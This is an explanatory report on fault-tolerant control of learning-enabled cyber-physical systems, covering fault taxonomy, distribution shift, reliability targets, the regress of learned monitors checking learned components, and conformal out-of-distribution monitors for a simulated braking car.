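# Fault-Tolerant Control of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems: When One Learned Component Checks Another

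## What is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, and how does one fail?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which computers control a physical process. Examples are cars with automatic braking, aircraft on autopilot, delivery drones and factory robots. Such a system is learning-enabled when at least one part gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, use the term "learning enabled component" for such parts, whose tasks range from classification to control. This report uses the shorter name "learned component".

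Fault-tolerant control, an older discipline, aims to keep a controlled machine stable, and if possible useful, after one of its parts fails. Engineers developed it largely for broken parts, such as jammed control surfaces and dead motors. A learned component can cause a crash even when nothing is broken, which is why much of the difficulty in making learning-enabled systems safe arises.

### The control loop

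Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into a description of what is there, planning software chooses what to do, and a controller converts that choice into commands. Actuators, such as motors and brakes, carry out the commands on the plant, the physical thing under control. The plant moves, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

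A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a city street in daylight. Its camera takes ten images a second, and a learned obstacle detector, which is a neural network, marks any obstacle in each image.

| Stage | In the example car | Does its behaviour come from training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Camera, wheel-speed sensors | No |
| Perception | Obstacle detector | Yes |
| Planning | Choice to continue, swerve or brake | In some designs |
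| Controller | Brake pressure, steering angle | In some designs |
| Actuators | Brakes, steering motor | No |
| Plant | The car itself | No |

Real vehicles have more learned parts than this. The U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical self-driving architecture with eight computer-vision components in its perception stage alone. Other designs have no separate stages. Xiang and colleagues describe cars in which a single network, trained on recordings of a human driver, computes the steering angle directly from the camera image.

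At 15 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 6 m/s², the example car needs 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 40 metres ahead, the car can travel another 21 metres, which takes 1.4 seconds, before it has to start braking. The camera delivers about fourteen images in that time, so the car can miss the obstacle in one of them without harm, but it will collide if it misses the obstacle in all fourteen.

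### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before it causes an error, and many errors never lead to failures.

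A corroded brake line is a fault. When it bursts under pressure, the lost pressure is an error. If no second brake circuit makes up for the loss, the car does not slow down and the braking system has failed.

The same terms apply to the obstacle detector. If its training data contained no overturned trailers, that gap is a dormant fault. When an overturned trailer lies across the lane and the detector misses it, the car's internal map shows a clear road, which is an error. If the error persists through all fourteen images, the car does not brake, which is the failure. The word "adjudged" matters here because another investigator could reasonably place the fault in the training procedure, or in the decision to let the car drive on that street.

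### What control engineers do about a broken part

Classical fault-tolerant control works in three steps: detect that something is wrong, isolate the part responsible, and reconfigure the controller to manage without it.

*Fault-tolerant Control Systems* (Jiang, 2005) explains that fault detection relies on comparing expected behaviour with observed behaviour. A mathematical model of the plant uses the commands so far to predict a sensor reading, ŷ, which is compared with the actual reading, y. The difference, r = y − ŷ, is called the residual. It stays near zero, apart from noise, while the plant is healthy, and software raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, while a high one causes missed detections. To isolate the fault, or identify its source, the system uses the pattern of residuals, because a stuck valve and a leaking tank affect the measurements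 differently. To reconfigure, it either selects a controller that engineers prepared in advance or computes a new one on the spot. Both methods require enough redundancy for the remaining parts to be physically able to do the job.

In April 1977 the pilot of Delta Flight 1080, an L-1011 airliner, did all this by hand. One of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch an aircraft up and down, jammed at 19 degrees up, and the pilot had no indication of the jam. The pilot drew on flying experience to work out how to fly the aircraft with its other controls, and landed it safely. Two years later the crew of an American Airlines DC-10 had about 15 seconds to respond to a failure, and the aircraft crashed. According to Jiang, the two accidents sped up research on automating what the Delta pilot had done.

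A modern version runs on a small drone. When a quadrotor loses one of its four rotors, the twisting forces of the other three no longer cancel and the body spins fast. The standard remedy is to give up control of yaw (the direction in which the drone points) and keep control of height and position. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that does this without outside help. Its failure detector checks the measured rotor speeds and the drone's estimated motion 200 times a second. When a rotor fails, the controller and the path planner both adjust to what the damaged drone can still do. Four plates on the landing gear slow the spin enough for the laser scanner to keep mapping obstacles. With a failed rotor, the drone flew through cluttered rooms and a forest without a map made in advance.

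Much of the literature assumes that faults will be detected. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) proves that a drone with a dead rotor will converge to its path and stay on it, but it assumes a reliable module for detecting and isolating the fault, and an instantaneous switch to three-rotor flight. This is a strong assumption, but leaving detection to others is sensible for rotors because they know how to build the module, whereas building one for a learned component is most of the problem.

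### Why a learned component does not fit the scheme

In the example of the car and the overturned trailer, no part of the car is broken. The network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) are the same as they were that morning, the processor works, and the image is sharp. Standards bodies treat this as a separate kind of hazard. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. It complements older standards, which concentrate on malfunctions.

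The detector has no comparable residual because it lacks a separate prediction ŷ. For a rotor, physics supplies ŷ. For the detector, ŷ would be the correct answer to whether the image contains an obstacle, and a car with another dependable source for that answer would hardly need the detector. No formula supplies it either. The National Academies committee points out that it is unclear how one would even specify formally that an image contains a car. Some checks can partly substitute for the residual, since a radar echo may contradict the camera and a trailer should not vanish between one image and the next. But these checks only test consistency, so a detector that misses the trailer in every image can still pass them.

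Reconfiguration is also harder with a learned component. A controller can safely stop using a failed rotor because the rotor will stay failed. The detector's mistakes depend on the input, so after missing the trailer it may well get the next thousand cars right. Removing it permanently would discard a component that nearly always works, and an identical replacement would produce the same output for the same image. The car needs a check on each input as it arrives and a safe response when the check fails, such as switching to a simple verified controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

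The detector does report a confidence with each answer, and a low value looks like a ready-made alarm. A typical classifier computes a score z for each class it knows and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the two classes are "obstacle" and "clear road", with scores of 1 and 6. The formula gives "clear road" a confidence of 99.3 percent. For the same scores, it gives the same confidence whether or not the image resembles the training data, because no term in it measures distance from that data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that this output is often "confidently wrong" on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can calibrate the confidence values by adjusting them until, for example, answers with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. But calibration requires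 data that resemble what the system will meet in use, and it is hard to keep accurate when conditions change.

Then there is the specification. An engineer can test a brake valve against a written requirement. The specification of a learned component, the National Academies committee writes, is a set of training examples, and it is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. Between the examples, safety rests on an assumption of smoothness: an input that lies between two training inputs should produce an output between their labels. Training minimises an average error over all N examples,

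(1/N) Σ_i loss(f(x_i), y_i),

where f(x_i) is the network's output for input x_i and y_i is the correct answer. An average can improve while rare cases get worse. It can also improve for bad reasons, as with a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. So a detector can be right on every image in its training set, and in that sense meet its specification in full, and still miss the trailer. Avizienis and colleagues allow for this in their definition of failure: a service also fails when it complies with a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for.

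### Distribution shift and the operational domain

Write P_train for the probability distribution that produced the training data, over pairs of an input x and its correct output y. Write P_test for the distribution that the system meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between them. Sinha and colleagues sort shifts by what changes:

- In covariate shift the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. A vision model trained on daytime images goes to work at night.
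- In label shift the mix of right answers changes. A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians.
- In concept shift the relation between input and answer changes. A drone's actuators wear out, and a learned model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate.

An ordinary mechanical fault, such as a worn actuator, can cause distribution shift for a learned component. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists hardware and software faults in the surrounding platform among the causes of shift, along with changes in the environment and changes of context, such as a car taking a tunnel because its usual bridge is closed. Training in simulation is another cause, and it is common because real recordings of rare and dangerous situations are hard to get.

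An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those the component trained on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that no precise definition is generally agreed on. Such inputs correspond only roughly to the ones a component gets wrong. A network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it may misread a rare one even when the distribution has not shifted, because the training set held too few like it.

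Designers write down a system's operational domain, the set of conditions in which they intend it to work, such as motorways by day in good weather. This domain need not match the training distribution, which is whatever the data happen to contain. The overturned trailer lies on a city street in daylight, within the example car's operational domain, but is still out of distribution. The National Academies committee calls such surroundings open worlds, meaning that new kinds of object will turn up even when the system stays within its operational domain.

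Staying there is also difficult. Satellite positioning can establish that a car is on a motorway, but detecting fog or failing light takes a camera and usually another learned component, which makes its own errors. The committee found that the validity of such detectors depends on the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment.

### The reliability gap

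*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas "in safety-critical systems, we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". The National Academies report similarly compares the 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

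The gap is real, but dividing 5 percent by 10⁻⁹ doesn't measure it, because the two figures have different units. Accuracy is a rate per input, while in aviation 10⁻⁹ is usually a rate per flight hour. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this number from a target of fewer than one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

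Converting one unit into the other requires knowing how strongly the detector's misses depend on each other, which an accuracy figure does not show. Suppose the example car's detector misses an obstacle in 5 percent of images, and the car meets one obstacle an hour that it must brake for. If the misses were independent, the chance of fourteen in a row would be 0.05¹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the car's failure rate would be nine orders of magnitude below the aviation target. If whatever caused the first miss also causes the other thirteen, the chance is still 0.05, and the failure rate is more than seven orders of magnitude above the target. The independent figure deserves very little trust, because causes such as a trailer's shape or low sun persist through the 1.4 seconds in which the fourteen images are taken.

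Road testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet would have to drive about three billion hours without such a failure to support that rate with 95 percent confidence.

The FAA's guidance also requires designers to assume that any single element will fail during any one flight, however improbable that is, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. The rule applies to airliners, not cars, but by its standard a car that depends on one learned detector to notice a trailer is unacceptable whether the detector is 95 or 99.9999 percent accurate. The car needs something else that can catch the miss, and if that is another learned component, it may miss the trailer too.

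## Why does checking one learned component with another lead to a regress?

A second component can watch the obstacle detector and raise an alarm when its answer looks wrong. Engineers call such a component a monitor. If the monitor also comes from training, the reasons for doubting the detector apply to the monitor too. The argument has four steps:

1. A learned component in a safety-critical role must fail extremely rarely, and engineers cannot show that it does.
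2. The system therefore needs a monitor that checks the component during operation.
3. The monitor has to judge inputs, such as camera images, for which nobody can write down a rule that gives the right answer. Its designers therefore train it on data.
4. The monitor is now a learned component in a safety-critical role. Engineers cannot show that it fails rarely enough, so it needs a monitor of its own, and so does that monitor.

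It is widely accepted that learned components need a monitor. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) attributes this need to training data being necessarily limited. The claim that the monitor must also be learned is more debatable. If a learned controller balances a pendulum, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the measured angle with a limit. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), whether the monitor must be learned depends on the specification. A monitor can check behaviour against a clear statement of what is safe, but if engineers have only samples, it has to predict from them whether the current input is safe.

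In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) want engineers to treat every learned component as an untrusted black box and guard it from outside. The guard may be highly assured traditional software, but they concede that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may itself use AI.

### Detectors for the unfamiliar

The National Academies committee describes two kinds of monitor for learned perception, both of which usually involve learning. A novelty detector, which the committee wants for every learned component, raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data and the component cannot process it reliably. An operational-domain detector checks whether the whole system is still within its operational domain and stops it from operating outside it.

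To train an operational-domain detector, engineers try to "surround" the domain with examples of ways to leave it. For a car that may drive only on motorways, by day and in good weather, these would include dusk, fog, snow and side streets. A classifier learns to distinguish these examples from conditions inside the domain, and engineers set its threshold to catch essentially all departures without too many false alarms. This is hard, but engineers can at least identify conditions such as fog in advance and film them.

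Examples of novelty are harder to collect, and the committee calls the idea of collecting them "paradoxical". If engineers photograph a hundred overturned trailers to train a novelty detector, they would usually do better to add the photographs to the obstacle detector's training set, but then overturned trailers are no longer novel. The committee's workaround is to list the ways the world can be expected to vary, such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles, and to collect or synthesise examples along each of them, but this covers only the variation that somebody thought of.

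The way novelty detectors work adds to the difficulty. They turn each input into internal features and check whether these differ from the features of familiar inputs. The committee writes that deep networks are "lazy", meaning that they learn only the features their training task requires. A network that learned to tell cars from lorries may have no feature that changes when a vehicle lies on its side. The trailer's features could then resemble those of ordinary scenes, and the novelty detector would not flag it. The gap in the data that made the obstacle detector miss the trailer would then also have made its monitor miss it. More varied training data make this less likely, but the committee sees no guarantee that the data will vary in every way that matters.

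Engineers can still estimate how good a novelty detector is. They hold back some known novelties during training, test the detector on them, and repeat with more and more novelties in the training set. The resulting curve forecasts the error rate, but the forecast is sound only if the known novelties are representative of future ones. Similarly, the test data for the operational-domain detector must represent the states outside the domain, which is easier to assure if an independent team specifies and collects the data. According to the committee's Finding 3-7, these assumptions "cannot be checked prior to deployment". Conformal prediction, a method for attaching guaranteed error rates to a model's outputs, needs a comparable assumption about future data.

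The regress is worse than the four steps suggest, because the evidence for a monitor can be weaker than the evidence for the component it watches. A carmaker can test an obstacle detector on as many images of ordinary cars and pedestrians as it wants, but it cannot sample the objects nobody has thought of, which are the ones a novelty detector is meant to catch.

### Why testing does not end the regress

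Engineers can't end the regress by testing the last monitor in the chain if its failure rate must be as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. They would have to test it for an impractically long time to show that it needs no further check.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper of 1993, start from a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with rate λ would have had at most a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

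e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, it gives the three billion hours mentioned earlier, or about 340,000 years for a single vehicle. Ten thousand vehicles would need to drive continuously for 34 years without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli give an even stricter example, in which a flight system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

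Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a person should believe after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can be 99 percent sure that the next ten hours will also be failure-free, but the chance of a failure-free billion hours is about one in a million. To raise that chance to 50 percent, the observer must first watch a billion hours without a failure.

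Any confidence beyond what the test supports has to come from elsewhere. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, but the test lasts only a thousand hours. The observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system meets the goal.

Both 1993 papers are about ordinary software, so the limits of testing apply there as well as to neural networks. But engineers have other evidence about ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini list simple designs and small changes to trusted designs as sources of prior confidence, though they think both help less with software than with other engineering. Engineers can also read a conventional program's code and sometimes prove things about it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, which they don't know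 about a learned component. Engineers have little of this other evidence for a learned monitor, so they rely heavily on testing.

Simulation can supply millions of virtual test hours without waiting for a real car. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster and cheaper computers have made far more extensive testing feasible. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But as the number of simulated hours grows, the main doubts become whether testers can trust the simulation and the "oracle", which decides whether each outcome was correct. For a novelty detector, the simulator would also have to generate objects that its programmers never imagined.

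Retraining causes a further problem. The National Academies committee says that systems in open worlds need a continuous outer loop, in which engineers collect new kinds of object and retrain the network to handle them. Each retraining changes the design, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault. They saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving nonstop accumulates about 7 million hours in a month. If its makers update the monitor monthly, and hours on the old version do not count for the new one, no version gets more than a four-hundredth of the three billion hours.

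### What an imperfect monitor is worth

A monitor does not need to be as reliable as the whole system, because its mistakes matter only when the component it watches has also made one. The four-step argument is based on the opposite assumption.

Take some illustrative numbers, this time counting whole encounters with a hazard instead of single images. The car's obstacle detector misses 1 hazard in 1,000. The monitor overlooks 1 in 100 of those misses and catches the rest. The share of hazards that get past both is

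0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

A mediocre monitor has made the car a hundred times safer, assuming that every alarm leads to a safe response.

Testing also looks more practical at these levels, but the detector misses it requires are hard to collect. The rule of three applies to trials as well as to hours, so testers could support the monitor's figure of 1 in 100 with about 300 detector misses, all of them caught. If they wait for the misses to happen on the road, they need about 300,000 hazards, as many as they would need to test the detector and monitor together for a rate of 10⁻⁵. If they stage or synthesise the misses, they get only the kinds they thought of.

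The multiplication itself is valid only if the monitor overlooks 1 in 100 of the misses that actually happen. Suppose that in 10 percent of the detector's misses, whatever defeated the detector also defeats the monitor. Perhaps neither training set contained an overturned trailer. In the other 90 percent the monitor performs as before. The share of hazards that get past both becomes

0.001 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.001 × 0.109 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

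This is eleven times worse than the independent figure, though still nine times better than having no monitor.

The regress suggests adding another monitor to watch the first. Let p be the detector's miss rate, c the share of its misses in which the shared cause defeats every monitor, and q the rate at which each monitor overlooks the remaining misses. If the monitors err independently in those remaining cases, the share of hazards that get past the detector and n monitors is

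p × [c + (1 − c) × qⁿ]

| Number of monitors | Hazards missed if all errors are independent | Hazards missed with a shared cause in 10 percent of detector misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ |

With three mediocre monitors whose errors are independent, the car misses one hazard in a billion. With the shared cause, the miss rate can never fall below p × c = 10⁻⁴, however many monitors are added. With a single monitor, making it ten times more accurate on the remaining misses lowers the rate only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Cutting the shared cause from 10 percent of misses to 1 percent lowers it to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

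The 10 percent is invented, and the true share for a given pair of components is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli show how wrong a failure estimate can be if it assumes independence. They consider three programs that vote on each output, so the system fails when two fail on the same input. Each program runs once a second and fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² an hour.

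A long test may not reveal the dependence. In another of their examples, each program fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independence predicts simultaneous failures at a rate on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. The real rate is 10⁻⁷, about a thousand times higher. Testers who ran the system for a hundred years would most likely never see two programs fail together, and might conclude that they fail independently.

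We should expect dependent failures even when separate teams build the components without any contact. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Fog at dusk is hard for an obstacle detector, and probably for the network that monitors it.

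The regress is therefore a problem of evidence and shared causes. It does not prove that monitoring is useless, since the monitor in the example catches 89 percent of the detector's misses even with the shared cause. But engineers cannot multiply the error rates of several similar learned monitors and present the product as the car's failure rate.

### Where the chain can end

Multiplying probabilities is valid for one kind of pair of channels. A channel is a component that can bring the system to a safe state by itself, and a demand is an occasion when it has to. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) begin with the usual warning that if two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, it doesn't follow that the system fails on one in a million. They then consider a complex channel A paired with a "possibly perfect" channel B, which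 is so simple that it may have no design faults.

Write p_A for the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B for the probability that B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it contains a fault. B either contains a fault or does not, whichever demand comes next. For given values of p_A and p_B, A's failure on a random demand is therefore independent of B's imperfection, and

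P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The bound holds even in the worst case, where a faulty B fails every time A does, so it does not depend on A and B failing on different inputs.

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Its secondary system does much less and does not depend on software. If engineers could justify 99 percent confidence that the secondary system has no design faults, the bound for the pair would be 10⁻⁵. That equals the figure for the car with an independent learned monitor, but it does not require assuming that the two systems fail independently. The engineers would still have to defend their values for p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be connected.

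A learned monitor is a poor candidate for channel B. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* judges it unlikely that a neural network can achieve possible perfection, given the many existing adversarial attacks (deliberate input changes that make a network give a wrong answer). Simple conventional components are better candidates, but their perfection is not certain. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

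Engineers have four main ways to stop the regress:

- Diversity reduces the share of failures with a common cause. The National Academies committee suggests adding radar and lidar (a laser scanner), which can work well when camera-based recognition fails. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for AI-based checkers that are both diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.
- A verified fallback is a simple controller, proved safe under stated assumptions, that takes over when the system rejects the learned one. Engineers then need much less evidence about the learned controller, but they do need a reliable way to decide when to switch.
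- A fence limits the system's actions or the region in which it may operate. Ordinary code can enforce a speed limit or keep a drone inside a boundary without judging whether a network has understood an image.
- Proof provides evidence about the learned component itself that does not depend on sampling its behaviour. At the end of 2024, according to the National Academies committee, verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception networks then in use.

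A fallback or a fence can depend on perception. Ordinary code can make a car brake for any obstacle within 30 metres, but something has to detect the obstacle first. If the code relies on the same learned detector that missed the trailer, the car will not brake. Conventional systems have had a similar weakness. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the data on the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Airbus flight controls use diverse software, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

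## How does a learned monitor decide that another component cannot be trusted?

Many learned monitors are novelty detectors that measure how much the current image differs from the training images, because the system has no correct answer on board to compare with the obstacle detector's. They also need a rule for how much difference is too much. Conformal prediction provides one by comparing each new input with a stored sample of familiar inputs.

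In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built a conformal monitor for a simulated emergency braking system. The car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. A learned component estimates the distance from 20 camera images a second, and a learned controller applies the brakes. The distance estimator was trained on 8,160 images with light rain at most, and its average error in such weather is about half a metre. In one run with heavier rain, its error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle. The simulated rain affects only the image and not the road's grip, so the perception error alone caused the collision.

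### From a camera image to an alarm

The monitor begins with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It trained on the same 8,160 images as the distance estimator, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The squared difference between the image x and the rebuilt image x̂ gives a strangeness score:

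s = ‖x − x̂‖²

The score means little by itself. To give it a scale, Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 more images under the training conditions and stored their scores. This is the calibration set. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration scores at least as high as its own:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ s) / n

Suppose the calibration set had ten images, with scores of 12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 23, 26, 30 and 41. A new image that scores 21 has five calibration scores above it, so p = 0.5 and the image looks ordinary. A score of 35 gives p = 0.1. A score of 60 gives p = 0, which breaks the next formula. Other versions of the method avoid this by counting the new image as part of the sample, which adds one to both the numerator and denominator and gives p = 1/11.

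A single low p-value is weak evidence, since one calibration image in ten would get p = 0.1 too. The autoencoder is of a type (a variational autoencoder) that includes some randomness, so it can rebuild the same image N times with slightly different results. The monitor computes a p-value for each and combines them:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

Statisticians call this kind of quantity a martingale, and it is easiest to understand as a gambler's holdings. The gambler starts with one unit and bets that the p-values will be small. The parameter ε sets how aggressive the bets are, and the integral averages over all settings so that nobody has to pick one. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the bets are fair and the expected holdings stay at one unit. A run of small p-values makes the gambler rich. With N = 10:

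| All ten p-values equal | M | ln M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 180 million | 19.0 |

Because M grows so fast, the monitor uses its logarithm. It adds this up from image to image in a running sum, a technique that engineers call CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ − d)

Subtracting the allowance d for each image lowers the sum C while images look ordinary, and the alarm sounds when C passes a threshold τ. In one published setting, d = 6 and τ = 156. Images whose p-values are all 0.1 never cause an alarm, because each adds 3.6 to C, which is less than the 6 subtracted. If the p-values are all 0.01, C rises by 13 with each image and passes the threshold at the twelfth, after 0.6 seconds.

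Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches, 92 of them with rain heavier than in training. With these settings, the monitor detected the heavier rain in all 92 and raised no false alarms in the other 108. Detection took 18.65 images on average, or 0.93 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 23 metres. By the rule of three, 92 detections without a miss support a miss rate of about 3 percent or lower, but this estimate applies only to rain.

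The monitor must also score each image before the next one arrives 50 milliseconds later. Rebuilding each image ten times took about 37 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but rebuilding it twenty times took 75, which is too long. A second version of the monitor replaces the autoencoder with a network trained to map every familiar image close to one central point, and uses the distance from that point as the score. This version takes about 2 milliseconds. Since it cannot produce several variants of one image, it combines the p-values of the last ten or twenty images instead.

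### What the conformal guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A set of scores is exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so that shuffling the new score in among the calibration scores would make no statistical difference. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top 1 percent at most 1 percent of the time. For any threshold a, and with the new image counted in the sample,

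P(p ≤ a) ≤ a

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.01 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent per image, averaged over possible calibration sets. A car with an unlucky calibration set can have a somewhat higher rate.

For a camera that takes 10 images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. A car that braked for each would be unusable. To reduce that to one an hour, engineers would have to set the threshold at 1/36,000. They would then need at least 35,999 calibration images, because p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. Lowering the threshold also lets more unfamiliar images pass without an alarm.

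The bound does not limit missed detections, because its derivation holds for any score s, even one that does not measure strangeness. If a random number generator replaced the autoencoder, the false-alarm rate would still be 1 percent, and the monitor would flag only 1 percent of overturned trailers. Whether it detects more depends entirely on the learned score, for which there is no guarantee.

Exchangeability also fails in a moving car because each image closely resembles the one before. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos tried to avoid this problem by using several reconstructions of a single image, and stated that the resulting p-values were independent and uniformly distributed. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) corrected this claim. All N reconstructions depend on the same image, so their p-values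 tend to be low together. One of the 2020 simulations had already shown this effect when the autoencoder could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign properly and the evidence for an unfamiliar scene grew until the car had passed the sign.

The correction means that the gambler's bets are not fair, and the final alarm has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. The alarm performed well because it uses the running sum and because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of d and τ that gave few false alarms and a short delay. Measuring the delay requires examples of the heavy rain that the monitor is meant to detect. They report that without the running sum, the values of M for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped by about 32 percent. When they tuned the monitor for zero false alarms, some settings missed one or two of the 92 rainy runs.

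*CODiT* (2022) describes a monitor for sequences of images. The monitor learns how familiar sequences change over time, computes several p-values for each short window, and combines them with Fisher's method, a standard test based on the sum of their logarithms. Its guarantee also covers only false detections.

### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

A monitor that scores inputs by reconstruction error can miss unfamiliar inputs, because an autoencoder sometimes rebuilds them well. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder can rebuild inputs perfectly even when they lie arbitrarily far from all its training data. Suppose every training point has two equal coordinates between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3). The autoencoder learns to store one number and copy it into both places. It rebuilds (0, 1) badly, as (0.5, 0.5),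 but it rebuilds (1000, 1000) without error. A conformal monitor would give (1000, 1000) p = 1, the value for the most ordinary input possible.

The proof covers linear networks, but Bouman and Heskes construct a similar case for a simple non-linear network and find the same behaviour in experiments on tabular and image data. In the example car, the autoencoder might rebuild an overturned trailer well because it has learned from other scenes to rebuild edges, shadows and flat grey panels like the trailer's.

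The opposite mismatch occurs when the input is unfamiliar but the monitored component still works. In another test, Cai and Koutsoukos simulated attacks in which black lines painted on the road were meant to steer a learned driving controller off course. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, showed the same mismatch with a small network that balances a pole on a cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, and under many of these settings the pole stayed up even though the motion no longer resembled the training data.

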